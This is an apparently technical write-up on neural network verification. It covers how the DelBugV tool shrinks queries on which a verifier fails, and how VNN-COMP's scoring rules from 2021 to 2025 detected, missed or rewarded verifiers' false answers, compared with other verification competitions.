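All three simplifications depend on the counterexample that one of the verifiers reported, here called I.

DelBugV's main method removes a whole layer of ReLUs. At I, each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs 0, and DelBugV fixes it to whichever it does there. The layer is then linear and can merge with the next one. If the two layers have weights W₁ and W₂ and biases b₁ and b₂, the merged layer has

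W = W₂DW₁ and b = W₂Db₁ + b₂,

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is active at I and a 0 for each inactive one.

For a convolutional layer, DelBugV first writes the convolution as an ordinary weight matrix. For example, a kernel (p, q) that slides over three inputs becomes a matrix with rows (p, q, 0) and (0, p, q). DelBugV then fixes the ReLUs and merges the layers as before. The matrix can be very large. In the Oval21 network used in the evaluation, the first convolution maps 3,072 inputs to 4,096 outputs, so its matrix has about 12.6 million entries, most of them 0.

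The remaining method merges two neurons in the same layer. Let v₁ and v₂ be the values that enter their ReLUs at I, and let u₁ and u₂ be their outgoing weights to a neuron in the next layer. If both are active or both inactive, one neuron replaces them. Its incoming weights and bias are the averages of theirs, and its outgoing weight is

u = 2(u₁v₁ + u₂v₂) / (v₁ + v₂).

At I the new neuron receives (v₁ + v₂)/2. If it is active, it therefore contributes u₁v₁ + u₂v₂, exactly as much as the two old neurons did together. If only one of the two is active at I, DelBugV deletes the other. (The printed formula takes v₁ and v₂ from the next layer, but the paper's own example uses the values given here.)

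DelBugV tries convolutional layers first, then fully connected layers from the output backwards, and finally pairs of neurons. It gives priority to pairs of inactive neurons with similar values. It makes the large reductions early because both verifiers run faster on a smaller network.

### A reduction step by step

The running example of Elsaleh and Katz has one input x, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output y, which makes eight neurons:

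a₁ = ReLU(10 − 5x), a₂ = ReLU(−2.5 − 0.5x), a₃ = ReLU(7 − x)

b₁ = ReLU(0.8a₁ − a₂ − 2a₃ + 8), b₂ = ReLU(0.5a₂ + 2), b₃ = ReLU(2a₁ + 0.5a₂ − a₃)

y = 0.25b₁ + 2b₂ + 0.5b₃

The query is satisfiable if some x between 5 and 10 gives a y between 5 and 10. At x = 5, y is 5, so the correct answer is sat.

The paper gives no bug for this network, so suppose that a verifier ignores the biases in every layer after the first. For x between 5 and 10, a₁ and a₂ are 0 and a₃ lies between 0 and 2. Without the constants 8 and 2, all three neurons in the second layer output 0, so the verifier computes that y is always 0 and returns unsat. The oracle returns sat with x = 5 each time.

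| Attempt | Resulting network | Range of y that the faulty verifier computes | Its answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the second layer of ReLUs | y = 0.2a₁ + 0.75a₂ − 0.5a₃ + 6 | −1 to 0 | unsat | kept, 5 neurons |
| Remove the first layer of ReLUs | y = 0.5x + 2.5 | 5 to 7.5 | sat | undone |
| Merge the neurons a₁ and a₂ | y = 0.675 ReLU(3.75 − 2.75x) − 0.5a₃ + 6 | −1 to 0 | unsat | kept, 4 neurons |
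| Remove the remaining layer of ReLUs | y = 0.5x + 2.5 | 5 to 7.5 | sat | undone |
| Delete the merged neuron, inactive at x = 5 | y = 6 − 0.5 ReLU(7 − x) | −1 to 0 | unsat | kept, 3 neurons |

Removing the last ReLUs leaves a bias only in the first layer, where the verifier reads it correctly, so the failure disappears. DelBugV tries this removal once more on the three-neuron network, without success, and then stops.

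The developer can now check the query by hand. The true range of y is 5 to 6, but the verifier computes −1 to 0. Both limits are too low by exactly 6, the value of the output bias, which suggests that the mistake is in how the verifier handles that bias.

### When one verifier is enough

If the faulty verifier answers sat with an invalid counterexample, DelBugV needs no oracle, because running the network on it reveals the error. DelBugV then skips the comparison in step 3 and keeps shrinking the query as long as the verifier's counterexamples remain invalid.

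Elsaleh and Katz's formulas suggest that, for a false unsat, a valid counterexample can replace the oracle verifier they say is always needed, provided only hidden layers change. The tester can take the counterexample from an attack or from a benchmark that planted it, and use it as I. Apart from rounding, each of the three simplifications leaves the network's output at I unchanged. The region and the property also stay the same, so I is a counterexample to every smaller network too. In the example, y is 5 at x = 5 in every row of the table. The tester can therefore recognise each later unsat as false by running the smaller network once on I.

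The counterexample should not lie exactly at the limit of the property, where rounding could make it invalid. In the example, x = 6 would be safer than x = 5 because it gives y = 5.5.

The same check would catch what Elsaleh and Katz call a "flip", in which a simplification makes the faulty verifier answer correctly and the oracle answer wrongly. They consider this unlikely because each change is local, and they suggest using several oracles that must agree. But the published acceptance test would keep a flipped query, since the two answers still differ. Running the smaller network on the reported counterexample would show which verifier is now wrong and take far less time than running another verifier.

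### Results on thirteen competition queries

To find failures, Elsaleh and Katz searched the 2021 competition for queries on which two verifiers disagreed. This led them to Marabou, NNV, NeuralVerification.jl and nnenum. They ran the competition versions of these four tools on 13 queries.

| Benchmark | Queries | Neurons before | Neurons after | Layers before | Layers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
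| ACAS Xu | 11 | 310 | 6 to 13 | 8 | 2 to 8 |
| MNIST | 1 | 1,306 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Oval21 | 1 | 9,326 | 12 | 5 | 3 |

Every network lost at least 95 percent of its neurons, and the two image networks lost more than 99 percent. The paper reports an average of 96.8 percent, but the average calculated from its neuron counts is 97.6 percent. It does not break the results down by verifier or report running times.

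The original MNIST network has 784 inputs, so the reduced network of 11 neurons can't have kept them all. Removing both hidden layers accounts for only 512 of the original 1,306 neurons, so most of the reduction came from merging or removing inputs. The paper describes the property as unchanged but doesn't explain how limits on 784 pixels carry over to a network with so few inputs. A developer would need to know this, because changing the input region could change the correct answer.

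The order of the steps affects the number of verifier runs more often than it affects the final size. On five ACAS Xu-sized networks, Elsaleh and Katz used only neuron merging and tried five ways of choosing which pairs to merge, each of which removed about 96 percent of the neurons. With an arbitrary order, 37.2 percent of the attempted merges succeeded, compared with 75.9 percent when inactive pairs came first. Removing 96 percent of 310 neurons takes about 298 successful merges, so the better order needs roughly 390 attempts instead of 800.

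They also compared removing layers backwards from the output with removing them forwards from the input, on seven queries. The two orders gave identical results on four. Working backwards was better on two, and on one of these it removed 96.7 percent of the neurons, compared with 80.6 percent working forwards. On the seventh, a convolutional network, working backwards removed no neurons, while working forwards removed 65.8 percent. DelBugV therefore handles convolutions first.

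### What a small network tells the developer

Six of the 13 reduced networks have only an input and an output layer, so they have no activation functions and are purely linear. The verifier still failed on them, so the remaining failure can't come from its ReLU bounds or from splitting on neurons. The developer can concentrate on how the verifier reads the file, interprets the property, calls an external solver or writes out a counterexample. One ACAS Xu network kept all eight layers but only 12 neurons, which suggests that the verifier's failure there depends on the ReLUs.

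Elsaleh and Katz don't name a root cause for any of the 13 failures or say how many were false unsat answers. Since 11 of the queries come from one family of networks, the same bug may have caused several of the failures. The experiment shows that failing queries can be made much smaller, but nobody has measured how much time this saves a developer.

The small query may also expose a different bug from the original one, because DelBugV checks only that the verifier is still wrong, not that it is wrong for the same reason. The original failure could come from a logical error and the new one from a disagreement caused by rounding, particularly if the counterexample is close to the limit of the property. The developer should therefore rerun the original query after each correction. If the answer is still wrong, the developer can run DelBugV again with the corrected verifier.

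### Bugs that resist shrinking

Some bugs appear only when the query contains the parts that DelBugV tries to remove. A verifier that wrongly drops branches of its search still answers correctly when it can decide the query without splitting, so DelBugV has to undo any step that makes the query this easy. A fault in the code for convolutions disappears when DelBugV replaces the convolution with a weight matrix. DelBugV then has to keep the convolutional layer and its thousands of neurons, though the failed step is a useful clue to where the bug is.

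A verifier's attack can also interfere with shrinking. Suppose the attack misses the planted counterexample in a SoundnessBench query, and the verifier's faulty proof code then returns a false unsat. Fixing ReLUs makes the network closer to linear, and on a linear network PGD moves straight towards the worst corner of the region. The attack may now find a counterexample before the faulty code runs. DelBugV would get a correct sat answer and undo the step, even though the bug is still present. Switching off the attack before shrinking would prevent this.

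DelBugV can remove only piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU. Its main method therefore does not apply to the tanh networks and vision transformers on which Marabou 2023 produced unexplained false proofs, although a small failing query would be especially useful for those cases. Elsaleh and Katz list sigmoid-like functions as future work. A natural extension would replace each such function with its tangent line at I, which also leaves the output at I unchanged.

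DelBugV doesn't shrink the property either, because Elsaleh and Katz regard most properties as simple already. But for the faulty "or" that Troxell and colleagues found, the property mattered more than the network. Two rival classes are enough to trigger that bug, and deleting alternatives from the property one at a time would have shown this.

### Possible extensions

Few later papers seem to build on DelBugV. Elsaleh and Katz planned to compare it with general-purpose shrinkers, which have since improved. Unlike ddmin, for example, *WDD* (2024) accounts for larger pieces of the input being more likely to contain part of the cause.

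DelBugV could also borrow directly from ddmin. It merges neurons one pair at a time and runs verifiers for every attempt. It could instead delete all the inactive neurons in a layer at once, which would leave the output at I unchanged. If the failure disappeared, it could try deleting half of them, then smaller groups.

A proof checker could replace the oracle in some cases. If the checker rejects a verifier's certificate, DelBugV could simplify the network for as long as the checker keeps rejecting the certificates the verifier produces. The developer would then have a small query to examine, even if no other verifier had answered the original query and nobody had found a counterexample.

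## Wrong answers in VNN-COMP from 2021 to 2025

Elsaleh and Katz took DelBugV's failing queries from the 2021 results of VNN-COMP, where verifiers had contradicted each other. In the competition's 2025 regular track alone, seven verifiers gave more than 13,000 answers that earned points. But the organisers usually don't know the correct answer to a query, so they need a rule for deciding that an answer is wrong, and that rule determines which errors appear in the record.

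### From voting to counterexamples

In 2021, a tool that answered sat did not have to supply a counterexample, so when two answers conflicted, the organisers could judge them only by the other tools' answers. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes two ways of doing this. One was a vote, in which the majority's answer counted as correct. The other was "odd-one-out", in which an answer counted as wrong only if a single tool gave it and all the others disagreed. If only two tools finished and they contradicted each other, the organisers left the query out of the scoring.

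Neither method establishes which answer is correct, and Bak and colleagues concede that the tool in the minority may have been right. The votes were also not independent, because Debona, one of the twelve entrants, was a modified version of another entrant, VeriNet, and OVAL used a bounding method that was also part of α,β-CROWN. The choice of method could decide third place, since OVAL had 582.0 points and ERAN 581.1 under one way of correcting for start-up time. The organisers awarded third place to both.

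The organizers replaced this system in 2022. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) explains that the burden of proof is now on the tool that answers sat. When tools disagree, a sat answer counts as correct if the tool supplies a valid counterexample, and every unsat answer to the same query then counts as wrong. Without a valid counterexample, the sat answer counts as wrong.

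Suppose tools A and B wrongly answer unsat on a query for which a third tool, C, finds a counterexample. The table shows the score each tool would have received in each year, excluding speed bonuses and assuming the counterexample is hard to find.

| What tool C does | Year | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers sat with a valid counterexample | 2021 | +10 each | −100 |
| Answers sat with a valid counterexample | 2022 | −100 each | +10 |
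| Times out | 2021 | +10 each | 0 |
| Times out | 2022 | +10 each | 0 |

The new rule reverses the result if C finds the counterexample, but not if C times out. Tools don't have to justify an unsat answer, which earns full points unless another tool refutes it.

VNN-COMP can therefore penalize a verifier for a false unsat answer or for a sat answer without a valid counterexample, and its summary tables count the two together. The penalized sat answers can include correct ones whose counterexample file was missing or badly written.

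### Points and checks by year

| Year | Correct answer | Wrong answer | How the organisers judged a sat answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10, or 1 for a violation that a simple attack finds | −100 | by comparing it with the other tools' answers |
| 2022 | 10 | −100 | valid counterexample required |
| 2023 and 2024 | 10 | −150 | valid counterexample required |
| 2025 | 10 | −150 | network run on the reported input, scored once exactly and once with a tolerance of 0.000001 |
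| 2026 | 10 | −150 | region checked exactly, outputs with a tolerance of 0.0001 |

The penalty in the row for 2023 and 2024 is inferred from the 2025 report, where Kaulen and colleagues describe 150 points as an increase over 2022. They also abolished the speed bonus, which was worth up to two points per query in 2021.

For each benchmark, the organisers divide a tool's points by the highest total of any tool and multiply by 100. They then add up the results across benchmarks, so a benchmark with 12 queries counts as much as one with 1,080. A tool with negative points on a benchmark receives 0 for it.

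Yearly penalty counts don't measure progress in soundness, because the entrants, benchmarks and checks have all changed. The 2021 record is especially hard to interpret. Bak and colleagues write that several tools produced mismatching results and suggest a follow-up study to find the reasons.

### The perfect score on vision transformers

A benchmark of vision transformers (ViTs) led to the best-known false record in the competition's history. The α,β-CROWN team proposed it for 2023 to encourage work on transformers, which contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than simple feedforward networks. Its two networks are deliberately small, with two and three layers, and classify colour images from the standard CIFAR-10 dataset. For each query, a verifier must determine whether the network still gives the correct label when every pixel value changes by at most 1/255.

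The team wanted queries that were not trivial to prove or refute. According to its description, which Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, it discarded every image for which PGD found a counterexample in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each, and every image for which a basic form of bound propagation gave a proof. It then drew 100 of the remaining images at random for each network and set a limit of 100 seconds per query.

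Marabou reported the whole benchmark as verified. According to Zhou and colleagues, no participant found a counterexample to any query, so the rules allowed Marabou full points. But its results were unsound because of a problem in how it used an external solver.

Zhou and colleagues cite the competition report as their source for this discovery: *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023). The competition took place in July 2023 and the report appeared in December, so somebody probably found the error in those five months. Zhou and colleagues don't say who found it or mention any change to the score. The organisers had no grounds for a penalty under the burden-of-proof rule, because it requires a counterexample and nobody had one.

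An unsound verifier can still give correct answers. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 queries in the same benchmark, PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67, so many of Marabou's answers in 2023 were probably correct, although its calculations did not justify them. The competition results could not show how often Marabou was wrong, but SoundnessBench later provided evidence on this with its planted counterexamples.

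Unsound results on a benchmark can also lower the other tools' scores, because each score is a percentage of the highest total. In 2025, α,β-CROWN had the highest total on the ViT benchmark, 1,250 points, and therefore scored 100. If another tool had answered unsat on all 200 queries and received 2,000 points, α,β-CROWN's score would have dropped to 62.5 and PyRAT's from 66.4 to 41.5.

The organisers had warned of this weakness in January 2023, half a year before the competition. Brix and colleagues wrote that a benchmark with no sat queries can't expose a tool that always answers unsat. They also wrote that "big soundness bugs are rare". The results up to then could support this only for bugs that had led to a contradiction with another tool, since nobody knew the correct answer to the other queries.

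### Two scorings of the same answers in 2025

The 2025 results show individual errors in more detail because the organisers scored the same answers in two ways. They had found that rounding could make a counterexample violate a property on one computer but satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published one set of scores with an exact check and another that allowed a counterexample to miss the specification by up to 0.000001. The official ranking uses the exact check.

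The exact scoring has 62 penalties and the scoring with tolerance has 495. All of them come from the regular track.

| Tool | Benchmark | Penalties in both scorings | Further penalties with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | SafeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 21 | 382 |
| SobolBox | SAT ReLU | 33 | 0 |
| SobolBox | ACAS Xu | 1 | 0 |
| NNV | CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | SoundnessBench | 0 | 18 |
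| CORA | SafeNLP | 1 | 0 |
| CORA | Cersyve (safety certificates for controllers) | 1 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | SoundnessBench | 0 | 12 |
| NeuralSAT | CIFAR-100 | 4 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | TinyImageNet (image classifiers) | 1 | 0 |
| PyRAT | MetaRoom (images from a moving camera) | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 62 | 433 |

All 433 further penalties are for unsat answers. For each tool affected, the number of accepted unsat answers falls by exactly the number of new penalties, while the number of accepted sat answers stays the same. SobolBox accounts for 382 of the penalties, as expected, because its unsat answers rest only on samples. The other 51 come from four tools whose usual methods are meant to produce proofs.

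The 62 penalties that appear in both scorings are harder to classify. CORA's error on the Cersyve benchmark is typical. Cersyve has six true properties and six false ones, and CORA received credit for all six proofs and for five counterexamples. Its wrong answer must be on the remaining false property, but it could have been either a false unsat or a sat answer with an invalid counterexample.

SobolBox's 33 penalties on SAT ReLU were probably for invalid counterexamples. Half of the 100 formulas have no solution, but SobolBox received no credit for any unsat answers. If the penalties had been for false unsat answers, it would almost certainly have answered unsat correctly on some of the formulas without a solution, because a tool that answers unsat when its samples reveal no violation should do so at least as often on those formulas as on formulas with a solution.

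### Points for both answers to one query

The exact scoring gave credit for 30 false answers on the 2025 version of SoundnessBench. All 50 queries had counterexamples, as documented in the benchmark's description, so every unsat answer was false. α,β-CROWN received credit for 50 sat answers, but NeuralSAT also received credit for 12 unsat answers and CORA for 18. These 30 unsat answers earned a total of 300 points in the official results.

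Under the burden-of-proof rule, NeuralSAT and CORA should have received penalties for giving contradictory answers to the same query if α,β-CROWN's counterexamples passed the exact check, and α,β-CROWN should have received penalties if they failed. The scoring most likely accepted counterexamples that were valid only within the tolerance but did not penalize other tools for contradicting them. The 2026 rules make this treatment explicit.

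The same thing happened at a larger scale on SafeNLP. α,β-CROWN answered all 1,080 queries, 433 as unsat and 647 as sat, and received credit for every answer. SobolBox received credit for 795 unsat answers, so at least 362 queries earned points for both sat and unsat. Most of these counterexamples are unlikely to be numerical accidents, because SafeNLP's networks are small and PyRAT also found 647 violations. Many counterexamples failed an exact check, possibly because attacks often push an input to the edge of the allowed region, where rounding can put a coordinate just outside it.

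A counterexample that is valid only because of the tolerance is weaker evidence against an unsat answer than one that is valid without it. PyRAT's two penalties on MetaRoom may be undeserved for this reason. Its developers say it accounts for rounding errors, and MetaRoom's queries cover camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. In regions that small, even a slight tolerance could admit inputs that the query excludes. This doubt doesn't apply to the false proofs on SoundnessBench, because the benchmark's makers planted the counterexamples.

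The two scoring methods produced the same ranking, except that NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place. SobolBox's total on SafeNLP fell from 6,950 points to −54,170, but its overall score fell by only 64.4 because a negative total counts as 0. It was last in both rankings.

### How filtering removes the evidence

Whether a false proof is detected depends heavily on which queries the benchmark's designers keep. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which has 200 queries on two large image classifiers. As with the transformers, the team removed images that a basic bound propagation method could verify. But it kept some images with known adversarial examples, about 18 percent of the set, to help identify unsound results.

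The precaution worked in 2025. NNV answered unsat on 190 of the 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 100 of them. Under exact scoring, NNV had the highest score on the benchmark and α,β-CROWN scored 67.9. With the tolerance, counterexamples contradicted 19 of NNV's answers. NNV's total fell from 1,900 points to −1,140, and α,β-CROWN's score rose to 100.

NNV's answers also did little to distinguish true properties from false ones. The competing tools found counterexamples for 29 of the 200 queries. NNV answered unsat on 19 of these and gave no accepted answer on the other ten. It answered unsat on all 171 remaining queries, and some of those answers may be false too. If 18 percent of the queries have adversarial examples, that is about 36 queries, seven more than the tools found.

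A possible cause is a method that NNV's developers say they have added for larger networks. It is based on conformal prediction, which uses sampled runs to estimate a range that contains the output with a chosen probability, and they acknowledge that its guarantees are only probabilistic. They don't say which benchmarks they used it on, but it would explain how NNV could answer so many queries that the other tools could not. If so, the 19 errors come from using a method that was never meant to give a proof, rather than from an implementation bug. The competition has no separate answer for "probably unsat", so an estimate earns the same ten points as a proof.

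If the team had filtered CIFAR-100 as it filtered the transformers, NNV's 19 errors would probably have disappeared from the record along with the queries. As an extreme example of how much depends on the filter, the table shows the points that a program would have received in 2025, with the tolerance, if it ignored its input and always answered unsat. The points are based on the counterexamples that other tools found.

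| Benchmark | Queries | Counterexamples found | Always answering unsat | Best actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 200 | 0 | 2,000 | 1,250 |
| NN4Sys | 194 | 0 | 1,940 | 1,940 |
| YOLO | 72 | 0 | 720 | 710 |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 1 | 440 | 600 |
| MetaRoom | 100 | 5 | 200 | 990 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 29 | −2,640 | 1,290 |
| SoundnessBench | 50 | 50 | −7,500 | 500 |

The program would have won the ViT benchmark by 750 points. It would also have won YOLO, a set of queries about object detection, and tied for first on NN4Sys, which concerns networks used in databases and other computer systems. SobolBox did receive points this way, scoring 1,070 on NN4Sys for unsat answers based on samples, while PyRAT received 400 for its proofs. SobolBox had not proved any of the 194 properties, but its answers were probably correct because α,β-CROWN proved them all.

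Less extreme faults also escape more easily when there are few counterexamples. Suppose that a bug makes a verifier answer unsat on a share q of the queries that have counterexamples, and that other tools find counterexamples for k queries. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one comes to light is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

For q = 0.1, this chance is about 95 percent with the 29 counterexamples in CIFAR-100, 10 percent with the one in LinearizeNN, and 0 when there are none. Real errors are rarely independent, so the true chance for CIFAR-100 may well be lower.

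Designers use attacks as a convenient way to filter out easy queries, which take up computing time without separating the entrants. They don't do it to protect unsound tools. The practice is older than the ViT benchmark. In 2021, the α,β-CROWN team removed from its residual network benchmark every image on which PGD succeeded within five restarts. The OVAL team chose the size of each region in its benchmark with a search that took into account where a standard attack stopped finding counterexamples.

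Filtering queries with a weak attack leaves some counterexamples that stronger attacks can find. For ml4acopf, a benchmark about electrical power grids, the designers adjusted the queries until a simple PGD attack failed, yet α,β-CROWN found five counterexamples in 2025. The ViT benchmark used a much stricter filter, with 1,000 restarts, and no tool found a counterexample there that year.

Teams can take the filtering into account. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) and *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) both report that participants chose their tools' parameters before the final test sets became public, so a team could not adjust its tool to individual queries. But participants discuss the benchmarks before they submit their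 tools, so a team can learn that a set contains no easy counterexamples and that a risky method is therefore unlikely to incur a penalty there.

Keeping queries with easy counterexamples helps only partly, because a tool with a good attack answers them before its proof code runs. The CIFAR-100 queries exposed NNV's unsound proof method because NNV searches for counterexamples with a fixed number of simulations, which found none of the 29. A verifier with the same proof method and a strong PGD attack would have answered most of these queries correctly and could have kept nearly all its points.

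NNV also gave the most unsat answers on YOLO, 71 of 72, compared with 61 for α,β-CROWN. On CIFAR-100, counterexamples contradicted one in ten of NNV's unsat answers. At a similar error rate, about seven of its unsat answers on YOLO would be wrong, but no tool found a counterexample to any YOLO query, and NNV received full points for all 71.

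## How a competition could penalise and audit wrong answers

VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for a wrong answer, but NNV lost no points on YOLO because nobody found a counterexample. A deduction deters guessing only if somebody has a fair chance of exposing the error.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a verifier can't settle a query, and its developers must choose between answering unknown, which earns 0 points, and answering unsat. Let w be the probability that the unsat is false, and d the probability that a false unsat comes to light. The answer then costs 150 points with probability wd and earns 10 otherwise, so its average value is

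10(1 − wd) − 150wd = 10 − 160wd.

Guessing pays whenever wd is below 1/16.

| Share of false unsat answers that come to light (d) | Guessing pays if the chance of error (w) is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.25% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 62.5% |
| less than 6.25% | any value, even 100% |

For a reward R, a penalty P and a detection rate d, the limit on w is R / (d(R + P)), so doubling d halves the limit, as does doubling R + P. When the organisers raised the penalty from 100 to 150 points, the limit under perfect detection fell from 9.1 to 6.25 percent. If only one false unsat in ten is detected, the penalty would have to be 1,590 points to keep the limit at 6.25 percent, and if none is detected, no penalty is large enough.

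SobolBox's 2025 results on SafeNLP show the effect of d almost in isolation, because Kaulen and colleagues scored the same 816 unsat answers twice. They counted 403 of the answers (49 percent) as false when they scored with a tolerance, but penalised only 21 of those 403 under exact scoring. That is a detection rate of 5.2 percent, just below 1/16. SobolBox therefore averaged 5.9 points per unsat answer in the official results, although about half of the answers were probably false. With the tolerance, the same answers lost an average of 69 points each.

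The calculation applies even if nobody is cheating, because developers face the same choice when they decide whether to enable a new bound formula they have not fully tested.

### How the floor weakens the penalty

VNN-COMP replaces a negative total on a benchmark with 0, which limits how much a team can lose on any one benchmark but also rewards risk-taking. Suppose a benchmark has 90 true properties and 10 false ones. A team's tested code proves 50 of the true properties and earns 500 points. Its new code proves all 90, but has a one-in-three chance of containing a bug that makes it also answer unsat on the 10 false properties. If other tools find all ten counterexamples, the new code earns 900 points without the bug and 900 − 1,500 = −600 with it, which the rule replaces with 0.

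Without a floor, the new code earns an average of 400 points, so the team should submit the tested code. The floor raises that average to 600, which makes the new code the better choice. The floor matters most when errors occur together, as they usually do when the fault is in one layer type. It also means that once a tool's total on a benchmark is far below 0, further errors there don't lower its score.

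A lower floor would be a compromise. If a tool could lose up to 100 normalised points on a benchmark, as many as it can win, the new code in the example would score −67 with the bug and 100 without it. Its average would be 44, against 56 for the tested code, so the tested code would again be the better choice. One bad benchmark still could not cancel out the results on all the others.

### Rules in other competitions

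SV-COMP, a yearly competition for verifiers of ordinary C and Java programs, uses nearly the same ratio of penalty to reward. Beyer and Strejček's *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* describes the 2025 edition, which evaluated 62 verifiers on more than 34,000 tasks.

| | VNN-COMP | SV-COMP |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proof | +10 | +2 |
| False proof | −150 | −32 |
| Correct violation | +10 | +1 |
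| False violation | −150 | −16 |
| Guessing a proof pays if wd is below | 6.25% | 5.9% |

The largest difference is in d. Every SV-COMP verification task comes with an expected result, so a tool loses 32 points for a false proof even if no other tool finds the violation. This makes d equal to 1 as long as the expected results are right.

In SV-COMP, a verifier that reports a program as correct must usually also supply a correctness witness, a file that helps a second program, called a validator, redo the proof. If no validator confirms the witness, the verifier scores 0 points instead of 2, even when its answer matches the expected result.

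These checks take a lot of computing time. Each verifier may use 15 minutes of processor time per task, and a validator may use another 15 minutes to check a correctness witness, but only 90 seconds to check a violation. Some areas, including memory safety, termination and Java, have no suitable witness format for proofs, so SV-COMP relies on the expected result alone there.

The validators can be wrong too, so SV-COMP scores them in a separate track. When nobody knows whether a witness is valid, the organisers accept a verdict if at least two validators reach one and at least 75 percent of them agree. Otherwise the witness doesn't count. This vote has the same weakness as VNN-COMP's voting in 2021, but it affects the validators' scores, not the verdict on the original program.

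SV-COMP divides a tool's points in each category by the number of tasks in that category and adds the results, so a negative score in one category lowers the total. Since 2025, only tools with a positive score can receive a medal. Teams can leave out whole categories, so a team that doubts its tool's support for a feature doesn't have to risk points on it.

Two older competitions, for solvers of logical formulas, are stricter. SMT-COMP ranks the solvers in each division by fewest errors and uses the number of correct answers only to break ties. The SAT Competition disqualifies a solver for a wrong answer. Its main track also requires a proof for every unsat answer, and a separate program checks each proof.

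Ranking by errors would change VNN-COMP's results a great deal. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 regular track, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v received no penalties, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, received one. If the organisers had ranked the track by errors first, Vibecheck would have won and α,β-CROWN would have come sixth. Disqualifying tools for any error would have removed eight of the thirteen.

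Even disqualifying a tool from only the benchmark where it was penalised could have changed the winner. α,β-CROWN's one penalty was on SoundnessBench, where it received 83.0 points. Without those points, its total would have fallen from 2344.0 to 2261.0, below Vibecheck's 2278.6. α,β-CROWN had given 3,164 accepted answers in the track, so a rule this strict would have made first place depend on one answer in about 3,000.

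These rules still need a way to expose errors. If a tool falsely proves properties in a benchmark where nobody can find a counterexample, it is recorded as having zero errors and ranks first under SMT-COMP's order.

### Do penalties change what tools answer?

The effect of a penalty on error rates is hard to isolate because entrants and benchmarks change every year. Two VNN-COMP entrants became much more cautious between 2025 and 2026, although the penalty stayed at 150 points.

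SobolBox answered unsat on 816 SafeNLP queries in 2025 and on none that earned or lost points in 2026. In the regular track, it received 55 penalties in 2025 under the exact scoring, or 437 with the tolerance, and 2 in 2026. NNV's unsat answers on CIFAR-100 fell from 190 in 2025 to 93 in 2026. Other tools found 33 counterexamples on that benchmark in 2026, and none contradicted NNV's answers.

Neither team attributes the change to the penalty. The official 2025 scoring had even rewarded NNV's doubtful answers, and only the scoring with tolerance exposed 19 of them. This suggests that publishing an error may influence developers even when they lose no points for it, although two tools are too few to establish this.

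### Using the answers that are already known

The simplest reform would be to score each verifier's answer against the known answer when a query has one. The reports on the 2025 and 2026 competitions both include a promise to explore this.

Scoring against the known answers would have corrected the official 2025 results for SoundnessBench, which counted 12 false proofs by NeuralSAT and 18 by CORA as correct. NeuralSAT would have had 300 − 1,800 = −1,500 points and CORA −2,700. Their benchmark scores would have fallen from 84.0 and 36.0 to 0, but both tools would have kept their overall places.

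The change would need only a new scoring script, but it would cover few queries. SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench together had 160 of the 3,373 queries in the regular track of 2026, or 4.7 percent. Teams choose which benchmarks to enter, so they can avoid both. The ACT and Bright teams, for example, did not list SoundnessBench among their benchmarks in 2026. The known answers also provide little evidence about code that verifiers don't run on these networks, such as the code for attention layers.

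### Hiding test queries among ordinary ones

Organisers could reach more code by hiding queries with known counterexamples inside ordinary benchmarks. The earlier calculation gives the number needed to make blind guessing unprofitable. If k of n queries have counterexamples that the organisers know, a program that always answers unsat receives

10(n − k) − 150k = 10n − 160k

points, assuming that no other errors come to light. This is negative once k exceeds n/16. In a benchmark with 200 queries, such as the vision transformers, 13 hidden queries would be enough to turn 2,000 points into −80.

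A verifier with a less extreme fault would lose much less. Suppose it wrongly answers unsat on each hidden query with a probability of one in ten, independently, and correctly answers unsat on all the other queries that hold. With 13 hidden queries, there is a 75 percent chance of exposing at least one error, but the tool would lose only 208 points on average. The organisers could instead withhold all of a tool's unsat points on a benchmark if it falsely proves a hidden query. This penalty would account for the doubt that the error casts on the tool's other proofs, which nobody has checked.

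The hidden queries must look like the rest. A separate network trained as in SoundnessBench would stand out in a benchmark with only two networks. Designers could find better candidates while filtering their queries. For example, the α,β-CROWN team could have kept some of the transformer queries for which PGD needed hundreds of restarts to find a counterexample. Those queries would have used the same networks as the rest, and their counterexamples would have been hard to find within 100 seconds.

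This method takes little extra work, because designers already run the attacks. But it finds only counterexamples that some attack can reach, and a verifier with a stronger attack will answer sat before its proof code runs. The organisers would also have to keep the counterexamples secret until the teams had submitted their tools, and replace the queries every year.

### Requiring proofs

A proof certificate would expose an invalid proof without anyone having to find a counterexample. Both recent VNN-COMP reports list mandatory proofs for unsat answers as a long-term goal.

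The more of the calculation a certificate records, the larger it is. A detailed one, like those in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, stores the multipliers that combine each branch's linear constraints into a contradiction, so the checker only has to multiply and add. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, so perhaps 1,000 linear constraints. At eight bytes per multiplier, one branch takes about 8 kilobytes and a million branches take 8 gigabytes. This rough estimate shows why Isac, Refaeli and colleagues worked on making certificates smaller.

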